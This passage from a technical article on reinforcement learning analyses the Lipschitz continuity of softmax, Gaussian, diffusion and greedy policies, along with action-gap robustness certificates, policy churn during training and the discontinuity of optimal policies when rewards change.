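For discrete actions, the actor's head outputs a score z<sub>a</sub> for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\beta z_b)}.$$

When the inverse temperature β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy approaches the greedy policy, which is not Lipschitz. Doubling every weight in the head has the same effect as doubling β, apart from any bias, so an actor with β fixed at 1 can still become very steep as its weights grow.

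To find the Jacobian, take logarithms, which gives ln π(a) = βz<sub>a</sub> − ln Σ exp(βz<sub>b</sub>). Differentiating both sides and multiplying by π(a) gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_a} = \beta\,\pi(a)(1-\pi(a)), \qquad \frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_b} = -\beta\,\pi(a)\pi(b) \quad (b \neq a).$$

The absolute values in the Jacobian's row for action a add up to 2βπ(a)(1 − π(a)), which peaks at β/2 when π(a) = 1/2. The largest such row sum is the matrix norm induced by the maximum norm, so the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most β/2 in that norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its column sums have the same bound. The largest column sum is the matrix norm induced by the 1-norm, so the Lipschitz constant is at most β/2 in the 1-norm too.

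Pravin Nair's proof in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* extends the bound to every p-norm. A p-norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 is the Euclidean norm. For any matrix J,

$$\|J\|_p \le \|J\|_1^{1/p}\,\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

Both norms on the right are at most β/2 and their exponents add up to 1, so the left side is also at most β/2.

The softmax with inverse temperature β has no Lipschitz constant smaller than β/2. With two actions, the Jacobian's norm equals β/2 when the scores are equal. With three or more actions, and an ℓp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the Jacobian's norm can come arbitrarily close to β/2 but never reaches it, because that would require two actions with probability 1/2 and the rest with probability 0, and a softmax never outputs exactly 0. Nair gives an example at β = 1 with ten scores, two of them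 0 and eight of them −20, where the ratio of output change to input change is 0.49999995. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4, which is too small.

Nair also tested the bound in Cart Pole. An agent with random initial weights collected a large set of states, and Nair perturbed the action scores directly. At β = 4 and p = 8, the measured constant was 1.9996, just below the bound of 2. In Lunar Lander, a task with four actions, the measured constants also grew in proportion to β and stayed below β/2.

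These measurements confirm the formula, but they are weak evidence about trained agents. An untrained actor usually gives left and right nearly equal scores, where a two-action softmax is steepest. A trained actor that goes left with probability 0.99 has a local constant of only 2 × 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08 at β = 4. The measurements also perturb only the scores, so they miss sensitivity from the trunk, which can be much of an agent's total.

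For a policy, a bound on the total variation distance is often more useful than a p-norm. Akbaş and colleagues prove that the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most β times the largest change in any score. Total variation distance is half of that sum, so

$$\text{TV}(\pi, \pi') \le \frac{\beta}{2}\max_a |z_a - z'_a|.$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Akbaş and colleagues use this to sharpen the bound to β/4 times the gap between the largest and the smallest change, counting decreases as negative. If the scores are the two Cart Pole Q-values above, a feature change of size 0.1 can move each of them by about 1. At β = 4 the first bound is then about 2, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. But the two changes differ by at most 0.2, so the sharper bound is 0.2.

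The same result applies to the categorical value head. If no logit changes by more than η, at most η/2 of the probability mass moves, and none of it moves farther than 20, the width of the range. The predicted return distribution therefore moves by at most 10η in Wasserstein distance, which is also the bound for its mean.

### Gaussian policies

For continuous actions, the head commonly outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The agent then draws noise ξ from a standard normal distribution and takes the action a = μ + σξ.

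To compare the policy at two observations s and s′, use the same ξ for both. The actions then differ by (μ − μ′) + (σ − σ′)ξ, and the average square of this difference is (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)². Pairing the actions in this way is one way to turn one distribution into the other, so the Wasserstein distance can't be larger than the average movement it requires:

$$W(\pi, \pi') \le \sqrt{(\mu - \mu')^2 + (\sigma - \sigma')^2} \le \sqrt{L_\mu^2 + L_\sigma^2}\;\|s - s'\|.$$

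A Gaussian policy is Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance whenever its mean and standard deviation are Lipschitz. For example, if the mean moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation by 0.04, the distance between the two action distributions is at most 0.05. Some agents learn a single standard deviation for all observations, so its Lipschitz constant L<sub>σ</sub> is 0.

The result differs between total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which many training algorithms use to compare an old policy with a new one. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of ln(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a drawn from p. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For two Gaussians with means μ and μ′ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²). The table shows the effect of moving the mean by 0.01.

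| Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | almost 1 | 50 |

If the mean of a Gaussian policy shifts by a small amount relative to σ, the total variation distance between the old and new action distributions is about 0.4 times the shift divided by σ. The factor 0.4/σ grows without bound as σ approaches zero, so no single Lipschitz constant in total variation distance holds for every σ. The KL divergence has the same problem because its factor, 1/(2σ²), also grows without bound.

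σ therefore affects any algorithm that uses KL divergence to limit each policy update. With a limit of 0.01, the mean can move by 0.014 at σ = 0.1 but by only 0.00014 at σ = 0.001.

The head usually outputs u = log σ, which guarantees that σ is positive, and many implementations clip u to a fixed range. The slope of σ = e<sup>u</sup> with respect to u is also e<sup>u</sup>, so σ is Lipschitz in u only if u has an upper limit. A limit of 2 keeps the slope below 7.4.

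The lower limit on log σ keeps σ away from zero, which gives the policy a finite Lipschitz constant in total variation distance. A limit of −5 keeps σ above 0.0067, so a mean shift of 0.01 gives a total variation distance of at most 0.54. Some implementations use a limit of −20, which allows σ to be as small as 0.000000002. The policy is still Lipschitz, but the constant is so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

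Motors have limits, so many agents pass the Gaussian sample through tanh, which maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is a non-expansion, so it never moves two paired samples further apart, and the Wasserstein bound still holds. Debes and Tuytelaars prove a result of this kind for linear maps with an offset, and their pairing argument works for any Lipschitz function. Squashing often makes the distance much smaller. Around a mean of 3, for example, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so moving the mean by 0.01 moves the action by only about 0.0001.

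Tanh does not change the total variation distance or the KL divergence between two distributions, because it is invertible. Distributions that barely overlap before squashing therefore barely overlap after it. To compute the probability density of a stored action, an algorithm may have to invert tanh to recover the original sample, which is difficult near −1 and 1, where the inverse is very steep. For example, the actions 0.999 and 0.9999 come from samples of 3.80 and 4.95.

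### Diffusion and flow policies

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps until an action remains. A flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field v, following dx/dt = v(x, t, s) from time 0 to time 1, where s is the state. Unlike a single Gaussian, both can represent several separate groups of good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

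*Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) describes both kinds of policy as one function, a = G(s, z), where the noise z comes from a fixed distribution. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, we can include all of it in z. The argument for Gaussian policies then applies, using the same z for two observations s and s′. If G(s, z) and G(s′, z) differ by at most L‖s − s′‖ for every z, the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions is also at most L‖s − s′‖.

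This only needs to hold on average over z. Suppose a policy steers left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability, and a small change in the observation raises the probability of right to 60%. The action then moves by 2 for a tenth of the values of z and stays the same for the rest, so it moves by 0.2 on average. An agent that always starts from the same z doesn't get this averaging, and if its z is in that tenth, its action moves by the full 2.

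The action distribution can be Lipschitz even when G is not. For example, if z is normally distributed around 0, a sampler that outputs z for one observation and −z for a nearby one has the same action distribution for both, although the action changes for almost every z.

For a flow policy, the velocity field determines whether G is Lipschitz. Suppose that v has a constant of M in the observation and K in the current point x. Two paths that start from the same z but receive observations a distance ε apart separate at a rate of at most Mε, plus K times the gap that has already opened. By time 1 the gap is at most

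$$\frac{e^K - 1}{K}\,M\varepsilon.$$

With M = 1, the factor multiplying ε is 1.7 for K = 1, about 29 for K = 5 and about 2,200 for K = 10. A Lipschitz velocity field therefore always gives a policy that is Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance, but the guaranteed constant can be very large.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the flow always pushes nearby paths apart. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) proves a much smaller bound for flows whose action distribution has a single peak. The distribution must be κ-log-concave, which for a Gaussian means a variance of at most 1/κ. The Lipschitz constant of G in the observation is then at most M√(1 + 1/κ), or about 1.41M for a Gaussian with variance 1. The theorem applies when the ideal velocity field is followed exactly, whereas a trained policy follows an approximate field in a limited number of steps, nine in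 most of the paper's experiments.

A large K can even bring paths together. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a diffusion policy that pulls every sample towards a target action with a strength proportional to K. Its Lipschitz constant in the sample is K, and the policy becomes nearly deterministic as K grows. A small change in the target can then produce a large total variation distance between policies, as it does for a Gaussian with a small σ. K measures only the response to the sample. The response to the observation depends on the target, so the policy jumps if the best action jumps from one observation to the next.

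*STEP* (2026), which presents a way to speed up diffusion policies for robots, measured the sensitivity of trained policy networks for twelve versions of six manipulation tasks. The largest local Lipschitz constants it found with respect to the partly denoised action ranged from 55 to 405. It also calculated estimates from the weights, which ranged from about 430 to about 120 million. These are not true upper bounds, because the calculation multiplies only the largest spectral norm from each of four parts of the network and leaves out the other layers.

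Errors need not grow over the denoising steps even when the Lipschitz constant is in the hundreds, because each step adds only a small multiple of the network's output to the action. In all twelve cases the distance to a reference action shrank, with measured ratios between 0.63 and 0.90 from one step to the next. *STEP* also offers a proof that each step shrinks errors, but it requires two non-negative terms to add up to less than 1, which is impossible because the first is always greater than 1. The measurements are therefore the only evidence for shrinkage.

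Pan and colleagues measured how policy outputs respond to changes in the observation itself. They compared flow policies with regression policies, which use the same network architectures but predict a single action directly. To perturb observations realistically, they slightly altered the robot's action, let the simulator move to a nearby state, and compared the policy's outputs around that state. The table shows their estimates, averaged over 100 states.

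| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block), state input | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, image input | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state input | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang (a precise insertion task), state input | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, image input | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The flow policy was less sensitive in every row, by 12% to 64%. The extra computing steps therefore did not make these policies steeper, which is consistent with the theorem for single-peaked distributions. Pan and colleagues also found no sign of separate groups of actions in the tasks they inspected. However, averages can hide a few very sensitive states, so these figures do not bound the worst case. The policies in both papers learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about diffusion and flow policies trained on reward.

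## Greedy action choice: where the Lipschitz property fails

A value-based agent ends each decision by taking the action with the highest Q-value. As the introduction noted, this step is not Lipschitz even when the Q-network is. A minimal example has a single number s as its state and two actions, a₁ and a₂, with Q-values

$$Q(s,a_1) = s, \qquad Q(s,a_2) = -s.$$

Both Q-values are 1-Lipschitz in s. The greedy policy takes a₁ when s is positive and a₂ when s is negative, and the actions tie at s = 0. If s moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the highest Q-value, |s|, is 0.001 before and after, but the action switches from a₂ to a₁.

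A softmax policy with inverse temperature β smooths out the switch. It takes a₁ with probability P, where

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{ds} = 2\beta P(1-P).$$

The slope is steepest at s = 0, where P = 1/2 and the slope is β/2.

| Policy | Slope at s = 0 | Probability of a₁ at s = −0.01 | Probability of a₁ at s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
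| Softmax, β = 10 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Softmax, β = 100 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Softmax, β = 1,000 | 500 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Greedy | none | 0 | 1 |

The softmax policy's Lipschitz constant here is β/2, the limit derived in the previous section, and it grows without limit as β does.

### Why the highest Q-value stays Lipschitz

The previous section used the fact that taking the maximum is a non-expansion in the maximum norm. To prove it, take two lists of Q-values, Q and Q′, for the same actions, and suppose that no entry differs by more than η. Let a be the best action in Q. Then

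$$\max Q = Q(a) \le Q'(a) + \eta \le \max Q' + \eta.$$

Swapping the two lists gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most η. If a perturbation of size ε changes each Q-value by at most Lε, it therefore changes the maximum Q-value by at most Lε, regardless of the number of actions.

In the example, |s| has a corner at 0 but no jump. When Q-values are continuous, the greedy action can switch from one action to another only where the two tie, so the switch does not change the highest Q-value.

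Q-learning trains the network towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, ·), where s′ is the next observation. If Q has Lipschitz constant L = 10 in the observation and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in s′ moves the target by at most 0.099.

The target in DoubleDQN, a widely used variant of DQN, can jump as the next state s′ changes, so it is not Lipschitz in s′ in general. DoubleDQN picks the best next action with the current network and looks up that action's value in an older copy. Suppose two actions tie for best in the current network, but the older copy values them at 20 and 50. The target then jumps by 30γ as s′ crosses the tie. If the two networks' Q-values never differ by more than e, the jump is at most 2eγ.

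### No greedy policy that ever changes its action is Lipschitz

For a deterministic policy, the total variation distance between its choices at two observations is 0 if the actions agree and 1 if they differ. If the policy had a finite Lipschitz constant L, this distance would be below 1 for any two observations less than 1/L apart. It would therefore be 0, so the policy would take the same action at both.

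We can divide a straight line between any two observations into steps shorter than 1/L. The action cannot change on any step, so it is the same at both ends of the line. In the example, if L were 1,000, we could divide the line from s = −1 to s = 1 into 3,000 such steps, so the action would be the same at both ends. But the greedy policy takes a₂ at one end and a₁ at the other.

The argument extends to any connected space of observations, meaning one that cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets. A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points. If L were finite, the policy would take the same action throughout a ball of radius 1/L around each observation. The set of observations where the policy takes a₁ would then be open, and so would the set of all other observations. One of the two sets must therefore be empty, so the policy is constant. Continuity alone would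 provide such balls, so a non-constant greedy policy on a connected space is not continuous, and therefore not Hölder continuous.

Some observation spaces are not connected. If a game stores each pixel's brightness in 256 levels and rescales it to between 0 and 1, any two different screens are at least 1/255 apart in the maximum norm. Every policy on such screens therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 255 in total variation distance. This bound is useless in practice, because changing one pixel by one brightness level can still switch the action.

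### How large an action gap protects the action

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-value at an input. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the list of Q-values, measuring a change in the list by its largest component. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's Q-value by at most Lε and raise any other action's by at most Lε. The best action therefore keeps its lead if

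$$\text{action gap} > 2L\varepsilon.$$

In the example, L = 1 and the action gap at s is 2|s|, so the action is safe whenever |s| > ε. This condition is exact, because a perturbation toward zero that is larger than |s| changes the sign of s and therefore the action.

In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) define the robust radius at a state as the distance to the nearest observation at which the policy takes a different action. Their agent, SortRL, scores actions with a network that is a non-expansion by construction (L = 1), and they prove that its robust radius is at least half its action gap. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the radius is at least the gap divided by 2L. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply both the gap and L by 10, leaving the radius unchanged.

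A loose bound on L weakens the certificate. With the product bound of 10,000 from the four-layer network described earlier, a perturbation of 0.01 requires an action gap above 200, about twice the largest possible return in Cart Pole. Measuring L in a norm that doesn't suit the perturbation has a similar effect. For the Atari network, an L of 1 in the Euclidean norm allows an error of 0.01 in every input to change a Q-value by up to 1.68, so the gap has to exceed 3.36.

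Even an exact L can make the condition too strict, because the condition is based on the worst case, in which the Q-values move in opposite directions. For the two-feature Cart Pole head in the previous section, a feature change of size 0.1 moves the difference between the Q-values by at most 0.2, so any gap above 0.2 is enough, but the condition requires a gap of about 2.01. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of Q-values is therefore better, since that constant is never more than 2L.

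Nie and colleagues define the training problem as finding the best policy whose action gap is at least 2ε in every state. On a connected state space, no policy that changes its action can meet this condition, because the gap is zero wherever the highest-valued action changes. An agent can at best confine ties to states it does not visit.

### What a changed action costs

Suppose that the true input is s, the agent observes s̃, and its action changes from a to b. Since b has the highest Q-value at s̃,

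$$Q(s,b) \ge Q(\tilde s,b) - L\varepsilon \ge Q(\tilde s,a) - L\varepsilon \ge Q(s,a) - 2L\varepsilon.$$

The new action's Q-value at the true input is thus within 2Lε of the best. In the example, let s = 0.01 and suppose the agent observes −0.01, so that ε = 0.02. The agent takes a₂, whose Q-value at the true input is −0.01, while the best action's is 0.01. The loss of 0.02 is below the limit of 2Lε = 0.04. The loss nearly reaches the limit when s is just under 0.02 and the agent observes a number just below 0.

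Perturbations therefore change the chosen action mainly where the network rates the best actions as nearly equal. In Cart Pole, for example, a good controller near the upright position can recover from a push in either direction, and the reward is 1 per step either way. Q* gives both actions the same value, so the action gap is zero, and a sensor error that switches the push does no lasting harm if the agent acts well afterwards.

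The guarantee is much weaker where the Q-values are steep. With a constant of 811 per radian, the minimum for the steep Cart Pole critic described earlier, an angle error of 0.01 radians could reduce the value of a single decision by up to 16.2. These losses can also add up over an episode, as discussed later.

### When the network's Q-values are wrong

The margin certificate and the value-loss bound both concern the network's own Q-values. Suppose that in the two-action example a badly trained network outputs 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ at every input. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its action gap is 1, so the certificate holds for perturbations of any size. But the network always takes a₁, and at s = −5 a₁ is worth 10 less than a₂.

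If no Q-value differs from the true one by more than e, each comparison between two actions can be wrong by up to 2e. The loss in true value is then at most 2Lε + 2e. With L = 10, ε = 0.01 and e = 3, the perturbation contributes 0.2 to the bound and the network's errors contribute 6. Reducing L below 10 would help such an agent little unless its Q-values also became more accurate.

### Epsilon-greedy, sampling and top-k selection

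An epsilon-greedy policy takes a uniformly random action with a small probability u and the greedy action otherwise. When the greedy action changes, a probability of 1 − u moves from the old action to the new one. With u = 0.01, the total variation distance between the policies on either side of the change is 0.99, compared with 1 for a purely greedy policy. Random exploration therefore shrinks the jump but removes it only if the agent always acts at random.

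Unlike greedy choice, a softmax policy has a Lipschitz action distribution, but each sampled action is still either a₁ or a₂. If the agent uses the same random number to sample at s = −0.01 and s = 0.01 in the example, with β = 10, the two actions differ for about 10% of random numbers. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A smaller perturbation makes a switch proportionally rarer.

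Top-k selection, a common way to sample from language models, keeps the k highest-scoring actions and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting probabilities jump where the actions ranked k and k + 1 tie. For example, if three actions have softmax probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, keeping the top two gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A tiny change in the scores decides which of the tied actions gets 0.25 and which gets 0.

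The jump at such a tie is at most 1/k, because the lowest-ranked of the k selected actions has at most an equal share of the probability. With k = 1, the policy is greedy and the jump is 1. The margin certificate also applies here. If the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th highest scores exceeds 2Lε, the same k actions stay selected, and the policy is Lipschitz within that fixed set.

### Continuous actions

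With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the greedy action is the one with the highest critic value. It can move gradually as the state changes, so the argument against a Lipschitz constant no longer applies. Whether it is Lipschitz depends on the shape of the critic's value curve over actions.

Suppose that for every state the critic is strongly concave in the action, so that its slope falls by at least μ for every unit increase in the action, and that moving the state by ε changes the slope at any fixed action by at most Hε. The slope at the old best action was zero, so after the state changes it is at most Hε in size. The new best action, where the slope is zero again, is therefore at most Hε/μ away. This means the greedy action is Lipschitz in the state, with a constant of at most H/μ. The same bound holds for several action dimensions, and also when the best action lies at the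 edge of a convex range.

For Q(s, a) = sa − (μ/2)a², H = 1 and the best action is s/μ. When s rises from 0 to 0.1, the best action moves by 0.1/μ, so it moves further when μ is smaller and Q is flatter in a.

| μ | Best action at s = 0 | Best action at s = 0.1 | Value lost by keeping the old action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

*POISE* (2026), which presents a training method for smoother controllers, derives an approximate formula for the last column: the value lost is about the squared change in slope divided by twice the curvature. This is exact for the quadratic critic here. With several action dimensions, the effect also depends on the direction of the change in slope. If a robot's critic has a curvature of 10 for one joint and 0.1 for another, a change of 0.1 in the slope moves the best action by 0.01 in the first joint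 and by 1 in the second.

These results in *POISE* require the critic to be concave around its best action and the change in state to be small. A trained critic need not be concave everywhere, so when *POISE* evaluates the formula at stored actions, it replaces each curvature with its absolute value and sets a minimum for it.

A concave reward does not guarantee a concave critic. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies control in continuous time, where the best action maximises the immediate reward plus the value gained by moving the state. This gain is the velocity of the state multiplied by the gradient of the value function. If the velocity is a curved function of the action, the gain can cancel the concavity of the reward.

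They prove that the best action is unique and Lipschitz in the value gradient, with constant

$$\frac{B}{\mu - CG},$$

provided that μ > CG. Here μ is the strong concavity of the reward, B limits how strongly the action affects the velocity, C limits how fast that effect changes with the action, and G limits the size of the value gradient. With B = 1, μ = 2 and G = 5, the constant is 0.5 for C = 0, 2 for C = 0.3 and 20 for C = 0.39. At C = 0.4, the guarantee disappears. When the action enters the velocity linearly, C = 0 and a strongly concave reward suffices.

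Without concavity, the greedy action can jump. Let the allowed actions lie between −1 and 1 and let

$$Q(s,a) = sa - (a^2 - 1)^2.$$

This critic has one peak near a = −1 and another near a = 1. The best action is exactly 1 for positive s and exactly −1 for negative s, and the highest value is |s|. The critic therefore reproduces the two-action example in a continuous action space. The best action jumps by 2 at s = 0, although the critic is smooth in both inputs. The maximum is still a non-expansion, and the value-loss bound of 2Lε still applies.

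Actor-critic agents train an actor to approximate this maximum instead of computing it, and a deterministic actor with a Lipschitz network cannot jump. If the actor outputs −1 for clearly negative s and 1 for clearly positive s, it must output 0 somewhere in between, at the bottom of the valley, where Q = −1. An actor with a Lipschitz constant of 20 needs an interval of s at least 0.1 wide to get from one peak to the other. A larger constant allows a narrower interval but makes the actor more sensitive to s there. A stochastic policy can avoid the valley by shifting probability gradually from one peak to the other.

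### Policy churn: when the weights change

The clearest measurements of how often greedy actions switch come from weight updates during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update changed the greedy action in a surprisingly large share of states.

Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN and a variant of R2D2 on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. The R2D2 variant is a larger agent with a recurrent network and 192 copies collecting experience in parallel. Both agents keep an older version of their network, called the target network. When this version was exactly one update behind, Schaul and colleagues compared the greedy actions of the two networks on stored game screens. On average, about 9% of greedy actions differed in DoubleDQN and about 6% in R2D2.

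In a survey taken before the result was published, more than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. At this rate, the greedy action changes about a million times per state over the ten million updates of a typical run. Much of this change does not affect performance. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the agent's score had stopped improving.

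The action gap explains part of this result. If an update changes each Q-value in a state by at most η, the greedy action there can change only if the gap is at most 2η. This is the margin certificate with η in place of Lε. Schaul and colleagues tested the role of the gap with Advantage Learning, which widens the gap by lowering the values of inferior actions, and churn fell substantially. In Catch, a toy game small enough to compute Q* exactly, the greedy actions that still changed late in training were mostly in states where Q* had a tie.

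Small gaps alone do not cause churn, since something must also change the Q-values. Churn stayed high with fixed training data, and also with actual returns in place of the moving training targets. It dropped sharply when the researchers trained only a linear function instead of a deep network. They concluded that the likely cause is noisy training of a network in which every update affects all states.

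These figures do not measure sensitivity to observations. Churn compares two sets of weights on the same screens, while an observation perturbation changes the screen with the weights fixed. An agent whose Q-values were nearly flat in the input could have high churn and still be insensitive to sensor noise. Wider gaps protect against observation perturbations only if L does not grow as fast, and Schaul and colleagues did not measure L. Their results show that many gaps in trained agents are small compared with the changes from one update.

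Later work measured churn, the change an update causes in a network's output for inputs outside the training batch, in agents without an argmax step. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found it in PPO, TD3 and SAC, which train a separate policy network. For a small update, the change in one state's Q-value is roughly proportional to the training error in the updated state times the dot product of the two states' gradients with respect to the weights, so the Q-values of states with similar gradients change together.

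Tang and Berseth also proposed a remedy, CHAIN, which penalises changes in the network's output on a second batch of data. In Breakout, one of the games they tested, it reduced both the changes in Q-values and the number of switched greedy actions. It usually raised returns as well. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, for example, PPO with networks four times wider than normal scored about 3,014 without CHAIN and about 4,917 with it. Exceptions included one large maze task, where penalising changes in the policy lowered the score from 30 to 27.

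Such gains are compatible with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn helps agents explore, because exploration needs far less churn than their agents produced. In their experiments, agents often learned well without random actions, because the changing greedy policy already varied their behaviour. Learning collapsed in most games when the agent took no random actions and also acted with the rarely updated target network. But acting with a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

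More recent studies connect churn to plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sequences of changing tasks. As the networks lost plasticity, the gradients for different states became more alike and churn increased. A version of CHAIN for this setting improved performance across 24 environments and beat related methods in most of them. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also identifies churn as a source of plasticity loss and proposes a layer that blends a fixed pathway with a learned one.

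### The policy cliff: when the reward changes

The reward can change as well as the observation and the weights. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the map from a reward function to the optimal policy for that reward.

The step from the reward to Q* is Lipschitz. Suppose that two reward functions differ by at most Δ at every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal Q-functions. Each Q-value is an immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value at the next state. Since the maximum is a non-expansion, D ≤ Δ + γD, and therefore

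$$D \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the reward moves Q* by at most 0.1.

Choosing the greedy action from Q* reintroduces the discontinuity. Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if the best action is unique in every state, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it. If two actions tie for best in some state, the map from reward to policy is discontinuous at that reward. To prove this, Xu raises the Q-value of one tied action slightly and works backwards to a reward function for which the new Q-values are optimal. Raising the Q-value by 0.001 makes that action the only best one and requires a reward change of at most (1 + γ) × 0.001, or 0.00199 at γ = 0.99.

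Choosing at random among the tied actions does not remove the jump. When one of m tied actions becomes the best, its probability rises from 1/m to 1, and the policy moves by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. An action gap still protects against small changes, as it does for observations. If the gap in a state exceeds 2Δ/(1 − γ), the best action there stays the same.

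Xu applies the result to language models trained by reinforcement learning. If the reward checks only whether the final answer is correct, a short and a long chain of reasoning that reach the same answer are equally good. A tiny penalty on length then makes the short one uniquely optimal, so the optimal policy jumps to it. This makes the policy discontinuous in the reward values. It is still continuous in the prompt, because there are finitely many token sequences up to a given length and every function on a finite set is continuous.

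The theorems describe exactly optimal policies, which real training does not reach. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained version, and Xu points out that this penalty breaks ties in favour of the pretrained model's habits. Sudden changes in a real model's style are consistent with the theory, but they could also come from the training process. Much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's published findings, although Xu also reports experiments that perturb several rewards at once.

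A bonus for acting randomly removes the discontinuity. The optimal policy is then a softmax of the Q-values with some inverse temperature β, and Xu proves that it changes by at most

$$\text{TV}(\pi, \pi') \le \frac{\beta}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\Delta.$$

The factor β/2 comes from the softmax, and 1/(1 − γ) comes from how Q* depends on the reward. At β = 1 and γ = 0.99 the constant is 50, so a reward change of 0.001 moves at most 5% of the probability. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes inferior actions. In the two-action example, a softmax policy with β = 10 takes the worse action 12% of the time at s = 0.1.

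## When the true value function is Lipschitz and when it jumps

Training pushes a critic towards the true value function, which can jump even though the network is smooth. Whether the value function jumps depends on the rewards, the transitions, the discount factor and, if it is the value function of a fixed policy, that policy.

### A sufficient condition for a fixed policy

The value function of a fixed policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state s′:

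$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}V(s')\big].$$

Suppose that the reward, the next-state distribution P(s, a) and the policy are Lipschitz, with Wasserstein distance between distributions. The reward has Lipschitz constants L<sub>r</sub><sup>s</sup> in the state and L<sub>r</sub><sup>a</sup> in the action, P has L<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup> and L<sub>P</sub><sup>a</sup>, and the policy has L<sub>π</sub>.

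Suppose for now that V has a constant L, and compare two states a distance d apart. Taking the same action in both changes the reward by at most L<sub>r</sub><sup>s</sup>d. It also moves the next-state distribution by at most L<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup>d, which changes the average of V by at most L times as much. The policy shifts its actions by up to L<sub>π</sub>d, which adds at most L<sub>π</sub>(L<sub>r</sub><sup>a</sup> + γL<sub>P</sub><sup>a</sup>L)d. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation therefore has a constant of at most A + γBL, where

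$$A = L_r^s + L_\pi L_r^a, \qquad B = L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a.$$

To remove the assumption about V, start from a function that is 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side again and again. The results converge to V, and their constants are at most A, then A + γBA, then A + γBA + (γB)²A, and so on. If γB < 1, this sum never exceeds a fixed limit, so V is Lipschitz with

$$L_V \le \frac{A}{1 - \gamma B}.$$

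Conditions of this kind go back at least to Hinderer (2005), cited in *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) proved a version for Lipschitz policies. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) restate it in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* with one constant L<sub>P</sub> for both state and action, so the condition is γL<sub>P</sub>(1 + L<sub>π</sub>) < 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves the version with separate constants for state and action.

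The table shows the bound for A = 1.

| B | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 100 | none |

At γ = 0.99, B must stay below 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the dynamics and the policy together may push nearby states apart by at most about 1% per step. Many simple environments exceed this limit. In a gridworld that Asadi and colleagues use as an example, two neighbouring cells can end up two cells apart after the same move, because a wall blocks one of them. That move has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so γ would have to be below 0.5.

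### Where the condition is too strict

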